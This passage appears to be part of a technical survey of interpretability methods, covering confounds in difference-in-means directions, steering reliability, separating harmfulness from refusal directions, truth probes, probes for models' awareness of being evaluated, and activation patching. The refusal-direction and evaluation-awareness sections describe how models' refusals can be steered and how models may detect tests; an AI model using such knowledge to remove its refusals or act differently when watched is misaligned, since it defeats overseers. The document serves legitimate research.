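In the middle row, a quarter of the pairs differ by +3 along the formatting axis and a quarter by −3. These differences cancel in a mean, but principal component analysis squares them before averaging. The average square is 4.5 along the formatting axis and 4 along the concept axis, so the first principal component follows formatting instead of the concept. Researchers who use this method therefore have to match nuisance features such as formatting within each pair.

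A probe could recover the concept axis even from the unbalanced prompts, because some of them have only the formatting and others have only the concept. If the formatting and the concept always appeared together, as topic and sentiment do in the film and restaurant reviews, both a probe and the difference in means would return (2, 3).

A researcher who can't balance the prompts can sometimes choose a better comparison group instead. When ojorgensen subtracted the average activation over stories of all genres from the average over sports stories, the words nearest to the result included "scoreboard" and "Wembley". Those words were missing when the comparison group was general text. The comparison group also affects what the direction represents. If love and hate are not opposites along a single direction, subtracting "hate" from "love" may produce a direction that adds one feature and removes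 another.

### Checks before naming the direction

The researcher should first test the direction on held-out data from another source, because new prompts from the same source share its confounds. In the unbalanced example, scoring with v gives 4 points for the concept and 5.4 for the formatting. On fresh prompts of the same kind, a random positive prompt outscores a random negative one 97 percent of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance). On a second source with the percentages reversed, so that the formatting is in 30 percent of positives and 90 percent of negatives, the AUROC is only 0.37. This test can't detect confounds that both sources share.

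Next, the researcher should shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the choice of layer. This shows how good a result the procedure can produce when the labels are random. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe can perfectly separate 1,000 such points under almost any labelling, so perfect separation of the training data is no evidence of a concept.

Averages can also mislead by chance. If each of the 4,096 entries varied independently with a variance of 1, the averages of two groups of 50 prompts with no real difference would be about √(4,096 × 2/50) ≈ 12.8 apart. A real shift of length 2 would be hard to detect against that difference. The problem is usually less severe because real activations vary mostly along fewer directions. Shuffling the prompts between the two groups and recomputing the difference shows how severe it is.

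Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect probes that memorise, which shuffling cannot do. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by remembering words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For a truth probe, one could give each city a random label, train the probe to predict these labels, and test it on new sentences about the same cities. If it predicts them nearly as accurately as it predicts truth, its success on truth may come from remembering which cities tended to appear in true sentences.

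The checks so far test what the direction can detect. To test whether the model uses the direction, the researcher can change activations along it and compare the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions. Any large enough change disturbs a network, so without this comparison an effect is little evidence that the model uses the direction.

In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers took the difference between the mean activations on thirty English prompts and on their Mandarin counterparts. They rotated early-layer activations on new prompts towards this direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the output moved. The difference in means had a marked effect at much smaller angles than random directions did, while most SAE directions behaved like random ones. The random directions were differences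 between activations on ordinary web text, which makes the comparison more demanding. Differences in means between male and female prompts, and between Python and Haskell code, gave similar results in Gemma. The later layers seem unusually sensitive to these differences in means, but a direction that mixed a concept with formatting could pass the same test.

The researcher should also check whether the individual pair differences d_i agree with their average v. If half of them are (3, 0) and half are (0, 3), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which matches none of them. Agreement is usually measured by the mean cosine between each d_i and v. A low value suggests that v may be an average of unrelated changes. A high value does not show that v is the right direction, since a shared confound also makes the pairs agree. In the formatting example, the mean cosine is 0.86 with the unbalanced prompts and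 0.78 with the balanced ones, even though balancing makes the direction exactly right.

### How reliably steering works

The last check is to steer with the direction and see whether behaviour changes as expected. Early reports mostly gave average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined individual questions instead. The researchers applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, mostly about personality traits or attitudes. For each question, they varied the steering strength λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed. In several datasets, steering shifted this difference in the wrong direction for almost half the questions.

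Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, but some datasets were still easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Balancing removes the letter's average effect from the vector, but the vector's effect on behaviour can still depend on the letter. Vectors generally kept working when the researchers added new instructions to the prompts, though less well on average, and they failed for several concepts.

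Changing the format of the training prompts did not make steering vectors reliable in tests by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They tried seven formats on Llama 2 7B, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Across 36 datasets, they built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. Every format shifted the answers in the right direction on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the format, 29 to 43 percent of the answers moved the wrong way, counting even very small moves. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

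The seven formats also produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors differ partly because some formats read activations just before the answer and others at the answer, and the model is doing different things at those two positions. A researcher who used only one format would not have seen that the direction depended on the format.

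Agreement among the pair differences did predict success. Datasets in which the differences pointed the same way had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a follow-up master's thesis that became public in 2026, found statistically significant correlations between this agreement and three measures of steering success. It used the same model and datasets, so it is a closer analysis of the earlier result rather than an independent replication.

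Braun also compared the length of a typical pair difference with the length of the average. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the mean cosine between each difference and the average would be about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 in the hardest. Even in the easiest datasets, the average was only a rough match for most of the pair differences used to compute it.

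Agreement was less informative when the prompts included instructions. Vectors built from just ten such pairs had cosine similarities above 0.95 with one another for most datasets, yet they steered no more reliably than vectors from the other formats. This is probably because every positive prompt in a dataset began with the same instruction, so the instruction's wording affected all the differences. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing datasets in one format than for choosing between formats.

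### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering, or the reverse. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses for 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. The detection test included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

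| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts alone | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component of the positive activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means and the probe were among the best detectors, but asking the model to include the concept was by far the best way to steer it. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, also steered better than both directions, scoring 0.615 to 0.741. The probe matched the difference in means at detection but scored less than half as much at steering. We would expect this gap if the probe's direction included entries that only cancel disturbances, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

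The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. Most of these concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary. The training data also had a confound. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones, so a difference in means could pick up the writer's style along with the concept. GPT-4o mini also wrote the difficult negatives, which limits this problem in the evaluation, but those were not in the training set.

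All these reliability studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact failure rates may not apply to larger ones.

### Why successful steering does not identify the concept

Suppose a model's later layers use the first entry of an activation and ignore the second. Adding (2, 0), (2, 5) or (2, −5) has the same effect on the output, even though the last two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.72. Someone who tested only one of these vectors and saw the output change could not tell which entry caused the change.

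Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this in general terms. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and no test of the output can distinguish v from v + v₀. How much freedom this leaves in practice is less certain, because J changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must have no effect on any of them.

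Their experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. For five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, they steered once with the difference in means and once with a principal component. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but classifiers rated the resulting texts almost the same, differing by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This similarity would be striking if each vector had a strong effect on its own, but two vectors that did almost nothing would also produce matching texts. This is a serious possibility because nearly opposite vectors appeared to have the same effect on sentiment.

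Besides directions that the model ignores, a steering vector can contain a second property that the model does use, as the mixture of truth and fame did. In the formatting example, (2, 1.8) and (2, 0) move the concept equally far, but the first also adds bullet points. A judge who rates only the concept may score them equally, so researchers should also measure properties that the vector is supposed to leave unchanged, such as layout.

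Concepts are *superposed* when they share a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that different mixtures of superposed concepts can give the same difference vector. For example, if three concepts lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (2, 2) could be two units of the third concept or two units of each of the others. Steering with (2, 2) can't show which mixture produced the difference, because it adds the same vector in either case.

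Failure to steer is not conclusive either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that for five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a nonlinear method could read the concept from a middle layer, but steering with the difference in means had no effect. Its explanation is that the model had the information in a form not yet aligned with its output, so moving an activation along the line between the two averages did not change the text it produced.

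## When one difference contains several concepts

Researchers usually name a direction after the property they meant to vary between two groups of prompts, such as harm or truth. For several of the best-known directions, later experiments showed that the groups also differed in something else, which the model represented separately.

### Harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one vector, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it tested. But chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups differ in what the user asked and in what the model is about to do. The vector could represent the harmfulness of the request, the upcoming refusal, or a mix of the two.

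To tell harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the mistakes of three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models had answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, the two combinations missing from the original comparison. The researchers separately averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average each kind of mistake resembled more.

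At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests mostly resembled each other, whether or not the model answered them. At the last token of the chat template (the fixed text between the request and the reply), refused requests resembled each other, whether or not they were harmful. Most earlier work had extracted its direction at this second position.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. Yet in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction up to 100 percent, so someone who only counted refusals would have had little reason to think there were two directions.

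To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so a harmless request should get the word normally used to refuse. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the answer began to switch from "No" to "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, it generally stayed at "No".

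The two directions had opposite effects, so they can't be the same. The test is weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' further suggestion that the refusal direction may leave the model's judgement of harm unchanged. A direction that promotes refusing words would favour "No" even if it also increased the harm the model attributed to the request.

Studies of training provide another kind of evidence for this separation. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their finished versions. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it easier to detect. In the finished models, the MLP layers wrote most of the refusal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

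Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3 through its training. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that the same contrast gave in the base model. This was about twice the upper limit expected by chance, so the base model had at most a weak precursor of the later direction. Directions for moral content, however, had settled by the end of the first stage of training, and later training rotated them once by about 40 degrees.

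He also asked which information the decision to refuse depends on. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, he copied parts of the moral representation from one request to the other, starting with a single harm direction and then adding more moral content. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgements changed, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction alone produced. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend specifically on harm rather than on broader moral content. In Llama, refusal did depend on the broader content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

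### When a low cosine is weak evidence

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement. In OLMo-3 their cosine was 0.10, which is too small to suggest a connection. At the token where he measured both, activations vary mainly along about 15 dimensions, so unrelated directions are much more likely to overlap. He estimates that 5 percent of unrelated pairs would have a cosine above 0.41. If activations varied equally in all directions, unrelated pairs would typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and 0.10 would suggest a connection.

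He takes the cosine of 0.10 as a sign that the model actively keeps refusal and moral judgement apart. That seems too strong, since by a rough calculation about a third of unrelated pairs would have a cosine closer to zero. It is safer to say that he detected no overlap. Similar caution applies to the cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, particularly because those directions came from two different tokens. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" is better evidence because it compares the directions' effects.

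Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that even directions at exact right angles can affect each other when researchers intervene on them. They found several refusal directions that remained independent under a stricter test that accounts for these effects.

### Whether refusal is one thing

A model can also decline a request because it lacks the ability or because the request is incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or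 missing information formed another.

Steering with any of the 11 directions made the model refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often, but the wording of the refusals varied by direction. One direction led the model to stress that it was not human, while others brought out moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Counting refusals would therefore suggest a single mechanism, even though their wording would suggest several. The counts were similar partly because, at the strength used for the main comparison, nearly every direction made the model refuse almost all the time. At moderate strengths, the safety directions took effect sooner than the others.

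Joad and colleagues propose that the different kinds of refusal share a core, with additions specific to each kind. Their evidence is that some sparse autoencoder latents were active for many kinds of refusal and others for only one or a few.

The 11 kinds of prompt might have differed only in topic. To check this, the researchers had a language model label the topic of every prompt. The labels fell into 18 groups, the largest containing 12 percent of the prompts, and each kind of refusal covered many topics. The researchers then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, and built new directions from the rewritten prompts. When they turned safety prompts into requests for abilities the model lacks, refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the remaining two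 rewrites had no measurable effect. The kind of refusal therefore affects the direction even when the topic stays fixed, though only one of the six rewrites showed a clear effect.

### Truth and negation

Pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have the same form and nearly the same words, but the true sentence is always the one in which the city belongs to the country. A model that represented only which places go together would therefore produce the same difference as one that represented truth.

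Negation separates truth from association. "Paris is not in France" is false even though the two places are closely associated. Marks and Tegmark (2023) included negated sentences in the datasets for *The Geometry of Truth* for this kind of reason. They found that the direction separating true from false could differ between affirmative and negated sentences, and suggested that another feature was positively correlated with truth in one set and negatively correlated with it in the other. Probes trained on both sets together transferred better to new datasets.

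Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, described the pattern with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then the activation is approximately

h = m + τ g + τp s,

where m is the average for the topic, g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Subtracting false from true gives 2(g + s) for affirmative sentences and 2(g − s) for negated ones. If g and s have the same length and are at right angles, so are these two differences, and a direction built from affirmative sentences is no better than chance on negated ones. If s is longer than g, it gets most negated sentences wrong.

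Averaging the two differences cancels s and leaves 2g, which is the main effect of truth in a two-by-two design. The s term is the interaction between truth and negation. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this analysis that distinguished true from false factual statements with 94 percent accuracy. They found the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

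We can be more certain that the second direction exists than of what it represents. For the sentences about cities, τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both give +1. The direction s could therefore represent either a form of truth that is sensitive to negation or whether two places go together, and these sentences can't distinguish the two. Cancelling s also doesn't prove that g contains only truth, because any other property that goes with truth in both affirmative and negated sentences would remain.

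### A search that needs no labels

Labels are one way for a researcher's mistakes to enter a direction. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without them. They took a yes-or-no question and made two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". Exactly one version should be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a probe p that gives the two versions opposite answers and does so confidently, by minimising

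[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

where x⁺ is the version with "Yes" and x⁻ the version with "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for giving both versions a probability of one half.

Every pair differs in the answer word, "Yes" or "No", so the researchers first remove that word's average effect. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". On average over six models and ten question-answering datasets, the resulting probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model.

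However, a probe can satisfy this objective without tracking truth. For example, it could assign probability 1 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0 to the "No" version when the question mentions a river, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that this works for any property that a question either has or lacks.

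The proof doesn't show whether this happens in practice, because the method normally uses a linear probe. Such a probe can find a property only if the activations linearly represent that property in combination with the answer word, as is also the case for truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the prompts, and the probes often detected which word was there instead of the answer to the question. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to detect her opinion.

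The experiments show that a low value of the objective can't be evidence that the probe has found truth. They don't show how often the method goes wrong on ordinary questions, because their prompts made the second property unusually prominent. Burns and colleagues' accuracy results are still evidence for the questions they tested, but computing them required labels, which the search did not use.

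### The choice of baseline

Sometimes the comparison group is a broad set of other words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey adds the vector for a word to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. To build the vector, he asks the model to "Tell me about" the word, records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the mean of the same measurement for 100 baseline words. The vector for "bread" therefore depends partly on which baseline words he used.

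If a different baseline changed what the model reports, part of what looks like awareness of a concept would be a response to the baseline. There seems to be no published test of this. One attempt stopped early because the model, Qwen3-4B, did not show the introspective behaviour.

The arithmetic helps to say what a test should look for. If a is the activation for the word and m₁ and m₂ are the means of two baselines, then

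(a − m₂) = (a − m₁) + (m₁ − m₂).

Changing the baseline adds the same vector, m₁ − m₂, to every word's vector. This shared addition alone is a poor explanation for why a model names "bread" after one injection and "justice" after another. It could more easily affect whether the model reports anything.

The addition should also be small if both baselines are random samples of similar words. If words differ from the overall average independently and by similar amounts, two baselines of 100 words give vectors for "bread" with a cosine of about 0.99. A baseline containing only foods would change the vector more, because subtracting it would remove much of what bread shares with other foods. A useful test would therefore vary the kind of word in the baseline and also inject m₁ − m₂ alone.

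A shared baseline can also make unrelated concepts look alike. Suppose two kinds of request and a set of benign prompts have average activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The averages for the two kinds of request have a cosine of 0, but subtracting the benign average from each gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. Joad and colleagues used the same benign prompts for 10 of their 11 directions, so cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are little evidence of a common core of refusal. The case for a common core depends more on the latents.

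### Known concepts with controlled correlations

For harm and truth, nobody knows in advance which concepts the model represents or how strongly they are correlated in the prompts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) controlled both by generating sentences from a grammar, so that each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could then vary how often positive sentiment, for example, appeared with science, and see at what point an extraction method confused the two.

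They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and measured how closely each method's best feature followed the true concept. Probes did best overall, and their results were fairly steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse. One type of autoencoder, which learns from pairs of sentences, did not get worse until the concepts were perfectly correlated. In principle, a couple of sentences in which one concept appears without the other are enough to distinguish them, so the decline is due to the methods rather than a lack of information in the data. The difference in means has no such threshold, because it includes the second concept in proportion to the correlation.

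By these measures, most of the autoencoders' latents responded to only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over many latents. The steering results were less encouraging. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues increased the latent with the strongest estimated effect on it and used probes near the output to see which concepts changed. They measured *selectivity* by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 and was mostly close to 0.3. At 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect, although they are spread over seven to nine other values.

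A second measure, *independence*, divides the effect of a concept's own latent on that concept by the sum of the effects of other concepts' latents on it. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. Scores were low even when the concepts had been almost uncorrelated in training, so correlated data can't be the only cause.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² values from 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They call such features *disjoint*, which they distinguish from independent. Suppose one latent raises sentiment by 3 and science by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and science by 3. Steering with both raises each concept by 4, the sum of the separate effects, so the latents are disjoint. They aren't independent, because each latent changes both concepts.

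A researcher who tests for pure insertion and finds no interaction between two candidates knows that each has the same effect with or without the other, but each may still contain several concepts. She still has to measure the other concepts, and the results can depend on which prompts she uses. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that steering meant to reduce unnecessary refusals largely preserved the refusal of harmful requests on familiar test prompts, but did not do so reliably when the form of the prompts changed.

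Mueller and colleagues' experiment shows that such mixtures occur when the researchers know the right answer and the methods score well on the usual measures. It used only four concepts and machine-generated sentences, so it can't show how common the mixtures are in ordinary text.

### Varying the second concept independently

Once a researcher suspects a second concept, she can collect prompts for all four combinations of the two concepts' presence and absence, then extract the direction again. A study of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how much the result can change. Researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from prompts that people had typed to a chatbot, and taken high accuracy as evidence that models represent being tested. But the two sets of prompts also differed in format, since benchmark questions have numbered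 options and a rigid layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) filled in the missing combinations for Llama 3.1 8B. She had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite users' prompts as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as evaluation prompts in a casual format. She trained one probe on the usual two groups and another on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

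| Prompts | Usual two groups | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' prompts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned the format. It classified almost every rewritten user prompt as a test, but none of the casual evaluation prompts. Devbunova had matched the usual two groups for length, but this did not stop the probe from learning the format. Rewriting users' prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

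The second probe's success is harder to interpret because it was tested on new prompts from the same four sources it had learned from. It could have done well by recognising lines of dialogue on one side and DeepSeek's rewriting on the other, without representing evaluation at all. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and neither classified any of them as evaluation. A bare harmful request may contain nothing that marks it as a test, but the result doesn't support the idea that the second probe detects tests in general. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which adopted controls for such artefacts, questions whether evaluation awareness is a single ability that a probe could detect.

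When all four groups are available, the researcher subtracts within each format, comparing benchmark questions from real tests with rewritten user prompts, and casual evaluation prompts with ordinary ones. She then averages the two differences with equal weight. If the result is close to her original direction, the suspected concept contributed little to it. If the two differences are very dissimilar, she should also report the interaction.

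Filling the missing groups can introduce new differences. Zhao and colleagues used requests that the model had handled wrongly, which are unusual almost by definition, since something about them led the model to treat them differently from the rest. Rewritten prompts reflect the writing habits of whoever rewrote them. A researcher can reduce this problem by having the same writer rewrite the prompts in all four groups, and by testing the new direction on prompts from a source not used in any of the groups.

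## Finding a candidate circuit by exchanging activations

A direction describes a property that a model represents at one place, but it doesn't show which parts of the model put that property there or use it later. To find those parts, researchers exchange activations between two runs of the model and see which exchanges change the answer. This method still relies on subtraction, so the assumption of pure insertion can fail here too.

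### The exchange and the score

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this pair to explain the procedure. The researcher first picks a measure, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". She runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the *clean run*) and records the measure. She then runs it on the Louvre prompt, the counterfactual, and saves the activations. In the *patched run*, she uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the output of the component she is testing with the one she saved. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If the measure was 4 in the clean run and is 1 in the patched run, the exchange lowered it by 3 logits.

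Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this as a score,

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the counterfactual, M_e(x) the activation that component e produces on x, and Y the measure. In the example, S = 1 − 4 = −3. To describe the model's behaviour on a whole dataset, the researcher averages over n pairs:

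Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, x_i, x_i′).

Positive and negative scores cancel in this average, so a component that helps by 2 on half the prompts and hurts by 2 on the other half gets an average score of zero.

A selection rule then turns the scores into a circuit:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ),

where A is the rule and Λ its settings. The simplest rule keeps the k components with the largest scores, ignoring the sign. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sorts the connections by score and searches for the smallest set that reaches a target level of performance. Either way, the size of the circuit depends on a number the researcher chose, even before one asks how much the scores vary between samples of prompts.

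Exchanging a component's output affects every later component that reads it. *Path patching* restricts the exchange to one route. Suppose head A influences the model's output. It may do so only through head B, or directly while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases. Path patching can, because it lets the researcher change what A sends directly to the output without changing what A sends to B. A connection tested this way is called an *edge*.

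### A faster approximation

Exact scores are expensive. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt, so 30,000 edges and 100 prompts would take six million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the scores of all edges for a pair of prompts from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient ∇Y, which records how fast the measure changes as each entry of each activation changes. The estimate is

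S(e, x, x′) ≈ (M_e(x′) − M_e(x)) · ∇Y.

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the rate of change at the clean activation stays the same all the way to the counterfactual activation.

The assumption can make the estimate too small or too large. Suppose the activation is a single number a, and Y equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. An exchange that lowers a from 3 to 0 lowers Y by 1, but the estimate is zero because the curve is flat at 3. Now suppose Y = √a and an exchange raises a from 1 to 4. Y rises by 1, but the slope at 1 is 0.5, so the estimate is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Syed and colleagues found overestimates like this among the edges with the most extreme scores.

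Some measures don't work at all with this method, such as the commonly used divergence between the patched and clean output probabilities. This divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

On the task of completing Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the real patching scores. *Edge attribution patching*, which keeps the k edges with the largest estimates, still did better on two of three tasks than a slower method that patches edges one at a time. The comparison measured how closely each method's circuits matched ones that earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. Edge attribution patching may rank edges well even if it poorly estimates how much each one matters. Syed and colleagues recommend using it to discard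 most edges and then testing the rest with real patches.

Later versions average the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example with the flat curve, as the activation goes from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −3, gives the correct answer, −1. This takes a few more passes through the model.

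### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit is one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, where the model has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. They worked backwards from the output. First they replaced what each attention head sent directly to the logits with its output on a version of the sentence that had three unrelated names. This had a large effect for only a few heads in the last layers. Three of them raised the logit for Mary relative to John, and two lowered it.

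The next step was to find what those three heads depend on. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* from other positions to determine where it attends, then moves *values* from those positions. The three heads seemed to copy whatever name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues looked for earlier heads that affect their queries and found four. They then traced the values of those four heads back to heads that work at the second "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and uses 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position.

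| Group | What the heads do | Evidence besides patching |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about each token to the next position | They attend mainly to the previous token in random text |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition | They attend to earlier copies of a token in random text |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal a repetition | They find and continue repeated sequences in random text |
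| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John | Without their signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to Mary and copy the name to the output | They pass a direct test of copying |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | They pass the same test with the sign reversed |
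| Backup name mover heads (8) | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | Their behaviour before the removal varies |

Patching located the relevant heads, but researchers needed other experiments to find out what the heads did. To test copying, for example, Wang and colleagues took a name's representation from near the start of the model and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

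Wang and colleagues also traced the signal for the repeated name's first position. When they replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences where that position was different, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed which name was repeated but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 percent as large. These earlier heads therefore mostly pass on a position. They did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve this purpose, and they skipped some checks on both groups of heads for lack of time.

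To check the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the gap between it and the circuit's was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance. They call this *faithfulness*.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads among others, had a gap of only 0.1. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to include those heads, even though the model has them and they affect its output. Wang and colleagues added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model and compares the damage:

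|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

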